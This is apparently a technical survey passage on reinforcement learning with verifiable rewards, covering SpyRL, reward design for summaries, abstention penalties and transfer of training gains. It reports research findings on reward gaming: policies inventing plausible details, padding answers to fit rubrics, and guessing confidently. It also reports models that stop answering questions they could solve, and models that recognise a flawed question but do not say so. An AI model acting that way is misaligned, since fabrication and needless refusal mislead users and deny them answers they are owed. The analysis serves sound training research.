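The puzzle's statements have one exact meaning, and each speaker always tells the truth or always lies. In the office, "sent" might mean that the colleague uploaded the file without telling anyone, and both people may be honest. The puzzle includes everything needed to find the answer, while the manager may have to ask for the email log or accept that nobody will ever know. The puzzle is short and nearly every word matters, but most of the manager's months of messages are irrelevant. The puzzle also comes with its question, while the manager has to choose one, and it might be better to ask how to prevent the next delay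 than who is to blame for this one.

A generator can restore some of this by adding statements that don't affect the solution, then trying every combination to confirm that the answer stays the same. It can also leave out a necessary statement so that more than one combination fits and the correct answer is "cannot be determined".

Ambiguity is harder to add to these puzzles, because the program needs one exact meaning for each sentence to decide which answers are right. Choosing which question to ask is even harder to include, because a program can check who the knaves are in a knights-and-knaves puzzle but has no rule for deciding whether that question was worth asking.

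## Games with a hidden answer set by the environment

A puzzle generator knows the right answer because it built the puzzle, but few people need the puzzle solved. In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang and colleagues keep the built-in answer but have the policy do the target task itself. They call the method reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). It has four steps:

1. The environment takes an input, such as a government report, and secretly chooses a fact about the round, for example which of five players will receive an incomplete copy. It records this fact.
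2. The policy does the target task from each copy, for example by summarising the report.
3. A model tries to work out the hidden fact from the outputs.
4. A program compares the guess with the record and calculates the rewards by fixed rules.

The hidden fact has to affect the quality of the outputs. If the summary from the incomplete copy contained a stray marker, a model could identify that summary without judging quality.

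### One round of SpyRL

SpyRL adapts the party game *Who Is the Spy?*. Five players share one policy, and a program picks one of them at random as the spy. For summaries and stories, the program hides a continuous 20% of the spy's input. All five write, and then each names the player it suspects or answers "N/A".

A vote earns 1 if it names the spy and 0 otherwise. The writing reward depends on the votes that each player receives:

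$$r_{\text{spy}} = -\beta\,(m_{\text{spy}} - \bar{m}), \qquad r_j = \frac{\beta}{4}\,(m_{\text{spy}} - \bar{m}) - \lambda\,(m_j - \bar{m})$$

where $m_{\text{spy}}$ and $m_j$ are the votes received by the spy and by another player $j$, and $\bar{m}$ is the average for the four players with complete inputs. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the spy competes with the others, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the others compete among themselves.

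The table shows an invented round with both weights at 0.1. *Vision-Zero* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used these values for an earlier version of the game, in which the spy received a blank image.

| Player | Input | Votes for | Votes received | Reward for voting | Reward for writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Complete | C | 0 | 1 | +0.11 |
| B | Complete | C | 2 | 1 | −0.09 |
| C (spy) | 20% hidden | B | 3 | 0 | −0.25 |
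| D | Complete | C | 0 | 1 | +0.11 |
| E | Complete | B | 0 | 0 | +0.11 |

The writing rewards add up to zero. Because the spy has a harder job, the algorithm subtracts a running average of recent rewards for the same role. If spies have recently averaged −0.30, C's adjusted reward is +0.05, and the update makes its summary more likely even though three players caught it. In a version of the game built on mathematical texts, Qwen3-4B's average score on seven reasoning tests rose from 41.4% to 50.4% with the adjustment and fell to 37.5% without it.

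Training alternates between voting and writing. In the mathematical game, updating both at once lowered accuracy on MATH-500 from 68.2% to 53.1%, while alternating raised it to 79.5%.

### The exact check applies to the votes

The environment recorded that C was the spy, so a program can grade every vote exactly. The writing reward instead counts other models' suspicions, so Player B lost reward when two voters guessed wrong, even though B had the complete report. Wang and colleagues describe the voting outcomes as fully verifiable rewards, but in their pseudocode they label the writing rewards "non-verifiable rewards made by detectors".

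The formula also shows how much the writers depend on judgment. Two players with complete inputs in the same round differ in reward only by $\lambda$ times the difference in the votes they receive, and every vote for either of them is a mistake. If the voters were perfect, all four players with complete inputs would receive the same reward in every round, the running average would cancel it, and they would learn nothing. They therefore learn to write well from a complete input largely through voters' mistakes. These mistakes help only if voters tend to suspect the weaker summaries, and no program checks whether they do.

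The voters' instructions for stories also resemble a rubric, listing signs of a spy that include a shallow story, weak narrative craft and low creativity. Voters see the original writing prompt and are told that the spy received no prompt, which doesn't match the 20% masking in the main description.

SpyRL is best understood as training a judge on an exact signal and using its opinions to train a writer. An ordinary language-model judge stays the same while the policy learns to exploit it, but SpyRL's voters keep learning from checked answers. An experiment with the mathematical game suggests that this continued training helps. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 72.3% with frozen voters, 71.6% without a spy, and 79.5% with the full method. Wang and colleagues didn't report the same experiment for writing, where the judge matters most.

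### Results on stories and summaries

The main evidence that votes reflect quality comes from 100 games of summarising and story writing. GPT-4o ranked the five outputs in each game from best to worst, and players with more votes had worse average ranks. But this comparison includes the votes for the spy, whose damaged input probably made its output worse. The result would be more convincing if it covered only the four players with complete inputs, because their rewards depend on finer distinctions.

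Human rankings are stronger evidence that training improved the stories. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous stories for 400 prompts, 200 from each of two benchmarks. The first two rows of the table show how often they ranked SpyRL's story higher. The last two rows show GPT-4o's preferences between SpyRL and models that learned from a rubric and a language-model judge.

| Compared with | Judged by | WritingPrompts | WritingBench |
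|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | People | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| Absolute Zero, which invents its own checkable problems | People | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Rubric rewards from Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-4o | 59.3% | 56.2% |
| Rubric rewards from GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.2% |

SpyRL roughly matched the model trained on GPT-4o's rubric scores, without the cost of an outside judge (about $900). The comparison may understate SpyRL's performance, since GPT-4o was also the evaluator and the other model had been trained on its scores. SpyRL did slightly better on novelty and emotion but worse on coherence (45.8% and 45.0%) and consistency (44.5% and 43.7%).

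Summaries also improved. On government reports, ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, rose from 30.2 to 36.7. Training on medical articles instead raised ROUGE-L by an average of 4.9 points on three sets of scientific and legal documents.

Training on summaries helped story writing more than training on stories helped summarising. The model trained on summaries improved most on the coherence of its stories, where it won 64.2% of its comparisons with the untrained model, and on their consistency (63.1%). The model trained on stories won 51.8% to 56.1% of its comparisons on five sets of summaries, but the untrained model scores 50.9% to 52.4% against itself under the same procedure, so the benefit is clear only for government reports and news. Training on the mathematical game, which made the model's stories worse, also made its summaries worse, with win rates of 41.7%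 to 45.6%.

### Qualities that masking doesn't damage

Suppose the players summarise a report on a city's water supply, and the spy's copy lacks the section on costs. A summary that never mentions costs looks suspicious, so the game rewards covering them. But the spy can write in plain language as easily as anyone else, so a voter that suspects summaries full of jargon will do no better than chance, and training will teach it to ignore jargon. As voters get better at finding the spy, their votes should depend less on plain language, or on any other quality that masking doesn't affect.

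This is a specification error, and it also affects qualities that masking does damage:

- **Selection.** A good summary leaves out minor points, but leaving out a minor section looks the same as never having seen it. The safest strategy is to mention everything.
- **Accuracy.** A spy earns more by filling the gap with something plausible. The same policy plays every role, so it may learn to invent details when its source is incomplete. ROUGE-L and win rates don't directly measure this.

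The large gains in novelty seem to contradict this argument, because hiding part of a prompt shouldn't make a writer less original. But a writer who doesn't know the full prompt probably writes more cautiously. The instructions tell the spy that its story can be slightly more general, so an inventive story that fits the prompt closely is good evidence that its writer saw the full prompt.

A developer could target other qualities by hiding a different fact. For example, the environment could secretly tell one player to write for specialists and ask the others to find that player, which would reward plain language. But the developer would have to choose each quality and find a way to degrade it, and the SpyRL experiments only test hiding parts of the input.

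### Rewarding a summary for what a reader can learn from it

Another group of methods hides the source document from a second model and tests how much that model can learn from the summary. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (2018) rewards a summary if a model can use it to answer questions about the document. A program derives the questions from a human-written abstract. A model could also answer such questions from a list of disconnected facts, and *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (2019) adds fluency to the reward.

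*CapRL* (Xing, Dong et al., 2025) applies the idea to image descriptions. The policy describes an image, and a language model that can't see the image answers multiple-choice questions about it from the description. The reward is the share of correct answers. If the image shows a red frisbee and the question is "What color is the frisbee?", the description has to mention that the frisbee is red.

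The writer's reward here comes closer to an exact check than SpyRL's does. A model still reads the description, but it answers a factual question instead of giving an opinion, and a program compares its choice with the stored answer. Xing and colleagues keep a question only if a model answers it correctly with the image and incorrectly without it, so that the reader has to rely on the description. According to *CapRL++* (2026), a later version, a policy rewarded by a model's overall judgment learned to write long passages only loosely based on the image. However, the question method doesn't lower the reward for a false statement if no question depends on it.

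*Reconstruction* does away with the questions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, train a small model to summarise the long histories that search and coding agents build up. The program splits a history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them. A frozen model tries to rebuild the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible blocks. A language-model judge then scores recall, the share of the hidden content that the model recovered, and precision, the share of the rebuilt content that the original supports. The reward is

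$$\text{average}(\text{recall} + \text{precision}) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{length of the summary}}{\text{maximum length}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a summary with a recall of 0.6 and a precision of 0.8 that uses half the permitted length earns 1.35. The judge can make mistakes, but it compares two texts instead of deciding how good a summary is.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether this difference matters by training with the same model, data and length penalty and changing only the rest of the reward. The scores range from 0 to 1.

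| Reward for the summariser | Web research (DeepSearchQA) | Coding (SWE-bench Verified) | Memory of conversations (LongMemEval-S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Judge's opinion of the summary | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No summary, full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The reconstruction reward beat the reward based on the judge's opinion in all three overall comparisons, but the judge's reward did better on the memory test's questions about facts that had changed, 0.71 to 0.43. Hiding half the blocks worked best. With a quarter hidden, the frozen model could rely on the visible text, and with three-quarters hidden, the task was probably too hard to give a clear signal.

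Recovering as much as possible is a sensible goal for an agent's memory, since the agent may need any detail later. A summary for a person has to select what matters, but scoring by reconstruction gives a page of routine output as much weight as a decision of the same length.

A game can also work without a judge. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025), one model summarises a student's past answers, and a second predicts the student's responses from the summary. A program can compare those predictions with the recorded responses.

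Rewarding a summary only for the information it conveys can encourage false claims. *MaxIM* (2026) reports that, on a set of chat conversations, rewarding only sufficiency (how well the summary can stand in for the original) led to contradictions in 6.48% of cases, compared with 4.27% when the reward also covered consistency and the final task. This is probably because a speculative claim earns reward whenever it happens to help the reader.

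## How checkable questions push models toward definite answers

A guessed answer to a checkable question sometimes gets a reward by luck, as a speculative claim in a summary can. Most conversions reward only correct answers, so a policy gets the same reward for answering "I don't know" as for answering incorrectly.

### When answering pays

Suppose a policy is asked what year a small town's library opened, and it has a guess that is right with probability $p$. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, guessing scores $p$ on average, so it beats abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing is never worse than abstaining under any grading that scores answers only 1 or 0 and abstentions 0, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

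A penalty $t$ for wrong answers changes the average reward for answering to

$$p - t(1-p)$$

which is above 0 only if

$$p > \frac{t}{1+t}$$

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Answer only above | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

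The correction for guessing in exams is a mild case. It deducts $1/(N-1)$ points for a wrong answer to a question with $N$ options, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at $1/N$, the success rate of a blind guess.

In GRPO, this pressure comes from comparing each output with its group's average. Suppose 15 of 16 outputs are guesses, each with a 5% chance of being right, and one is an abstention. At least one guess is right 54% of the time, and the abstention then scores below the group average and becomes less likely. Otherwise, all 16 outputs earn 0 and nothing changes. Without a penalty for wrong answers, no group ever makes abstention more likely.

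### Questions without one answer rarely reach training

Developers leave out questions that have no stored answer. Filters such as those Databricks applies to its research questions then remove many that are ambiguous or unanswerable.

This filtering makes the reward more accurate, but a policy can then train on thousands of questions without any where the right response is "nobody knows" or "it depends".

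A penalty for wrong answers doesn't solve this problem by itself. If a policy gets 95% of the filtered questions right, it should answer all of them even at a penalty of 9. Training then doesn't teach it to recognize unanswerable questions.

### What happens to abstention during training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) ran the most direct test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer: 600 word problems, 1,032 factual questions such as where all aliens live, and 246 competition problems that a model altered and people checked.

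Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterward. None of the four trained models refused more than 16% of any of the three sets. One problem asks which number somebody erased from a list of consecutive integers, but no longer makes clear where the list starts. A trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the final answer counts as a refusal, so a model that explains what is missing but still gives a number counts as a failure.

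In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question was how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight. A small language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

One well-known result is that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that this figure averages only two pairs of models. The result is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating worked solutions.

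Kirichenko and colleagues isolated the effect of verifiable rewards by testing Tulu 3 after each stage of its training. Imitation training and then preference training mostly increased abstention, but the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, reduced it. However, imitation training sharply reduced abstention on questions that lack a key detail.

Longer reasoning didn't improve abstention either. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's token limit from 512 to 4,096, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one set of flawed mathematics problems and fell on another. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding shorter reasoning makes models abstain more on such questions.

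### Where the loss begins

Tu and colleagues attribute the loss of abstention to verifiable rewards, but their test on factual questions suggests an earlier cause. The table shows how many questions each model left without a usable answer. The three families were tested on different numbers of questions, so the counts are comparable only within a family.

| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions | Calibration error |
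|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| The same size after imitating reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| The same size with reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| The same size after imitating reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| The same size with reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
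| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

The third column covers only questions that the compared models all attempted. The last column measures calibration. It sorts answers by the confidence that the model states, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. If the 14B instruction model was overconfident in every group, its error of 0.598 means that it claimed about 72% confidence on questions it got right 12.5% of the time. For the version that imitated reasoning, the same calculation gives about 80% confidence and 10.5% accuracy.

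The DeepSeek rows alone suggest that reinforcement learning made the model answer more questions and made it more accurate and better calibrated, but the Qwen rows don't fit this account. In the Qwen 14B family, unanswered questions fell from 1,136 to 102 after supervised training on reasoning data, before any reinforcement learning, and were at 103 after it. The 32B family shows almost the same pattern. The Qwen models attempted far more questions but did no better on the shared ones, and their calibration got worse.

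So reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the loss. It may still have contributed indirectly, because the Qwen models imitated solutions by DeepSeek-R1, whose training had rewarded right answers. R1's training also included stages of imitation, so we can't tell how much of the fall from 480 to 81 came from reinforcement learning. Format may also explain part of every fall, since a question counts as unattempted if a program can't extract an answer, and reasoning models learn to mark their final answers clearly.

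The most likely common cause is that the imitation data and the reinforcement learning questions consist almost entirely of problems with a definite answer, and the worked solutions always reach one. Verifiable rewards then move models further toward definite answers, as the Tulu 3 checkpoints and Song's experiments show. The Qwen models that had already imitated R1 rarely abstained, so their abstention rate had little room to fall further.

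Kalai and colleagues show that even before reinforcement learning, a model trained only to continue text will make errors about arbitrary facts. If 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear exactly once, it should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. Such a model can still be well calibrated, because log loss rewards accurate probabilities. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterward, although that training relied largely on human preferences.

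Whether answering more questions is an improvement depends on how much a mistake counts against the model. R1 attempted 399 more questions than V3, and Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy on the additional ones as modest. If a fifth of those answers were right, R1 would gain about 80 points on a test without penalties and lose about 240 on one that deducts a point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining, so R1's extra answers would raise its score on most published benchmarks.

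Models seem to keep the ability to recognise a bad question even when they stop acting on it. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in models' reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem has no solution but don't state this in their answers. That would make the problem easier to fix, because training would only have to get models to act on what they already recognise.

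### Adding questions that have no answer

Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to create these by altering existing problems, for example by deleting a necessary number. The policy received a reward of 1 for refusing an unanswerable problem or solving an answerable one, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows percentages after ordinary training and after training with the unanswerable problems. AMC 2023 is a set of 40 competition problems.

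| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | School-level problems solved (GSM8K) | AMC 2023 problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

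The gain on factual questions is striking because the models were trained only on mathematics. But the answerable test questions were all mathematical, so the results don't show whether the models also began to refuse factual questions they could have answered.

Song and colleagues call the loss of accuracy minimal, which is fair for the school-level problems but less so for the competition ones. The reward gives one possible reason. Let $q$ be the policy's estimate of the chance that a problem has no answer, and $a$ its chance of solving the problem if it has one. Refusing earns $q$ and answering earns $(1-q)\,a$, so refusing pays when

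$$q > \frac{a}{1+a}$$

For an easy problem with $a = 0.9$, the policy should refuse if the estimated probability that the problem is flawed is above 47%. For a hard problem with $a = 0.2$, the threshold is only 17%. The policy therefore learns to treat difficulty as a reason to refuse, even though refusing a sound problem gets no reward.

The right proportion of unanswerable problems also depends on the model. The smallest one hardly learned to refuse until the proportion reached 30%. At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered and found that only 87% were unanswerable, so training sometimes penalised the policy for solving a problem that still had an answer.

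### Paying for abstention

A penalty for wrong answers addresses the limits of the model's knowledge, not flaws in the question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) scores a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer $-t$, and suggests $t = 1$ for homework help and $t = 100$ for medical diagnosis. At $t = 100$, answering raises the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above about 99%.

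*TruthRL* (2025) describes how this changes a GRPO update. Suppose that one of eight outputs is right, four are wrong and three abstain.

| Output | Reward minus mean, no penalty | Reward minus mean, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.875 | +1.375 |
| Abstains | −0.125 | +0.375 |
| Wrong | −0.125 | −0.625 |

If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the update treats abstentions exactly like wrong answers. Adding a penalty makes abstaining more likely in this group, but abstaining would become less likely in a group that was mostly right.

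*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models. But the policy can also learn to abstain from everything. The 2026 paper on *KARL*, a method unrelated to Databricks's search agent of the same name, attributes this collapse to groups of outputs that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Training always reinforces abstaining in these groups, and they have the most influence on when the policy learns to abstain. If a model is right one time in ten and four outputs in each group attempt the question, 66% of the groups contain no right answer.

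Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested whether the threshold predicts the collapse. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 70.1% of a set of school-level word problems when it answered. If it treated every problem alike, answering would stop paying at a penalty of

$$\frac{0.701}{1-0.701} \approx 2.34$$

Well below the predicted value, the model almost never abstained. At about 2.9 it still answered, possibly because its accuracy improved during training. At about 9.4, four times the predicted value, it abstained on at least 99% of the problems, including ones it could solve.

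The threshold formula describes a policy that judges each question separately, answering the easy ones and skipping the hard ones. This model instead mostly switched between answering everything and answering nothing. The model is small and had only one or two runs at each penalty, but the result suggests that penalties as high as 100 are risky unless the model can already tell its good answers from its bad ones.

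Bottman and Oblomkov also studied a case where the definite claim is the one no program can check. A model classifies a program as correct or buggy. A test can confirm a bug if the model supplies an input that triggers it, but tests can't confirm that a program has no bugs, so simply rewarding the answer "correct" also rewards it when the program has bugs the tests miss.

When the reward for a confirmed bug was about 1.3 times the reward for answering "correct", two code models almost entirely stopped reporting bugs. When it was about four times as large, they reported more bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. A ratio of about 2.7 avoided both problems, but each setting was run only once per model.

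The order of rewards matters too. In logic puzzles with the same structure, Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded a model only for claims it could prove, then began rewarding one unproved claim. By the end of training, it gave the honest verdict 78% to 82% of the time, compared with 20% to 47% for a model that received the second reward from the start. Tu and colleagues propose a similar sequence for ordinary questions. They reward only correctness at first, then add a reward for supporting evidence, and add one for appropriate refusal once accuracy stops rising or calibration gets worse.

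Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in each prompt, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident because a mistake loses 9 points. They propose this for tests, but it could also suit training. If the threshold varied from question to question, a model would do poorly on the lenient questions if it always abstained and on the strict ones if it always guessed. Developers could also adapt the model to a new use by changing the threshold in the prompt.

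### Scoring stated confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, the policy can answer and state its confidence $c$. A program can score the statement with a *proper scoring rule*, which pays most, on average, for reporting the true chance. One example is the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the result. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the average reward is

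$$-\big[\,p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)\,c^2\,\big]$$

This is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $-p(1-p)$. With this reward alone, a policy can get the maximum by giving a wrong answer on purpose and stating 0% confidence. Adding the ordinary reward for a right answer raises the average to $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which grows with accuracy.

Low calibration error is a weaker goal than a high Brier reward. A model that is right on 30% of questions could assign 30% confidence to every answer and have no calibration error, but its confidence would not help a user decide which answers to trust. Its average Brier reward would be −0.21, while a model that assigned 100% to every correct answer and 0% to every wrong one would get 0.

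*The Missing "I Don't Know"* combines a proper score with separate rewards for right answers, abstentions and wrong answers. But none of the experiments above trained with a proper score, so they don't show whether using one avoids the collapse into abstention. The method also needs a checkable claim for each confidence figure, and a report contains dozens of claims. Kalai and colleagues point out that precise figures can also sound absurd, as when a model is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

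### Contested questions

Some questions have several defensible answers. Suppose a city asks whether it should charge drivers to enter the centre. Instead of just saying "yes" or "I don't know", a good response would explain that the answer depends on how the city weighs shorter journeys against the cost to poorer commuters, and on what it does with the revenue.

The rewards above would mostly discourage the good response:

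| Response | 1 for a match with a stored "yes" | The same, with a penalty of 1 | 1 for refusing, if labelled unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An account of the defensible answers | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The penalty makes this worse, because a verifier that finds no match marks the balanced account wrong. This is a specification error. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is incomplete.

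AbstentionBench includes questions whose answer depends on personal viewpoint. These were among the harder questions for the models it tested, while questions with no known answer were easier. But the benchmark records only whether a response abstained, and it counts caveats as abstention, so a response that argues for one side and adds a caveat could count as abstaining.

The closest training method is for questions that lack a needed fact. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives the highest reward for asking for the fact, less for a conditional answer, and less still for abstaining, and it penalises unsupported assumptions. For the dog, the model could ask for her weight or say that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight. A program could check that formula as exactly as it could check a number.

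A conditional answer also suits contested questions, but it is harder to check. Once the user gives the dog's weight, the question has one answer. But even if the city says it cares most about poorer commuters, experts may disagree about whether a charge would hurt them.

A developer could store a list of defensible positions and score how many the response covers. Only listed positions would then count as defensible, and the policy could raise its score by adding as many views as possible. Mahmoud and colleagues saw similar padding when a rubric mostly rewarded inclusion. Penalising unlisted positions would limit the padding, but it would also penalise sound arguments that the list's author had missed.

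Such training would also need questions that only look contested. For example, some people dispute that vaccines are safe, but a response that presents both sides as equally defensible would mislead the reader. Training only on contested questions would not teach a policy to tell the two kinds apart, just as training only on answerable questions does not teach it when to abstain.

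## Measuring whether gains on the checkable task reach the real one

A rising reward shows only that a policy is getting better at earning the reward. A developer needs a separate measurement to find out whether a policy trained on short questions about public transport also writes better reports for a city council.

| Measurement | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New questions like those in training | Whether the policy learned a skill or memorised answers | Specification error and lack of transfer, because the check is the same as in training |
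| Open-ended benchmarks scored by a language model | Large changes in how well the policy handles general requests | Convincing false claims, and gains that come only from length or style |
| Blind comparisons by people | Whether readers prefer the new outputs | Small gains, and errors that readers have no time to check |
| Results in real use | Whether the outputs did their job | The cause of a change, since users and tasks change too |

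Questions used to test for real gains must not have appeared in the model's training data. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of a mathematics problem, had them continue the text, and checked the final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 58.0% right on MATH-500 and 52.5% on AMC 2023, but none on the newer AIME 2025. AIME problems are harder, which may explain some of the drop, but a model can rarely solve a problem from a partial statement unless the full problem was in its training data.

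Language-model judges prefer long answers, so AlpacaEval 2.0 has a length-controlled win rate, and Arena-Hard has a version that adjusts for length and formatting. Neither correction removes other biases that the judge may share with the training reward.

People can also favour long answers, and blind comparisons need many pairs of outputs. A developer needs about 780 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that readers prefer the trained policy 55% of the time, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a 65% preference takes about 85 pairs. Gurung and Lapata's study of story chapters used only 20 per comparison.

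Results from real use are the closest measure of the target task, but they are hard to interpret. If complaints about a council's reports fall, the cause could be the new model or a more careful editor. An easier test is to ask the people who would use an output whether they would accept it, as METR did with the maintainers of software projects.

### Transfer from mathematics and code

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's reasoning, and another learned by reinforcement learning with a reward for the right answer. The table shows average accuracy on three groups of four tests each.

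| Tests | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tests that need little reasoning, such as reading and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues give 60.0 instead of 51.0 in the second row, but the four scores they list average 51.0.

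Imitation more than halved the scores in the last row, while reinforcement learning raised them. The gains in the second row are less impressive than they look because about two-thirds of the reinforcement-learning gain came from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. The imitation models reached similar scores on it, so the untrained model may have failed mainly because it didn't answer in the expected form. All twelve tests measure accuracy, and none requires long-form writing.

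Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

$$\frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100$$

For other reasoning, the index is 79.6 for the reinforcement-learning model and 741.5 for a second imitation model, which learned from solutions without long reasoning. The second figure is so high because the index divides by the improvement in mathematics, and that model barely improved there. The reinforcement-learning model still scored higher on three of the four tests, so a developer should compare the scores directly.

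*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found less transfer when comparing 18 published models with their versions before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other subjects, though six of the 18 improved outside their training subjects.

Hu and colleagues trained three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each, one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on mathematics also improved code, and training on knowledge-heavy subjects also improved mathematics. All three copies scored lower in law, medicine and finance after training.

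Other studies also found uneven transfer. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with new mathematics problems but hardly with code or science, and made larger models worse at a logic puzzle. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, training on mathematics raised puzzle scores from 9.07% to as much as 24.08% but lowered coding scores. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) agrees with Huan and colleagues that reinforcement learning does less damage than imitation, but reports only limited gains outside mathematics.

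The starting model may explain part of the disagreement. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on each of four subjects, and its MATH-500 score rose by about 20 points each time. Such a gain probably comes from mathematical ability that the model already had but rarely used well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why mathematics, code and science benefit from training on other subjects, while logic and work with tables improve mainly with their own data. Huan and colleagues started from a base model, which had plenty of unused ability, whereas Hu and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to reason.

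### Transfer to open-ended requests

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also tested open-ended requests, and varied the training prompts and the reward separately. Each run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 5,000 prompts, which were competition mathematics problems, web questions from many subjects with reference answers, or ordinary chat requests. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model that was not given a reference answer.

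| Training prompts | Reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
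| Chat requests | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

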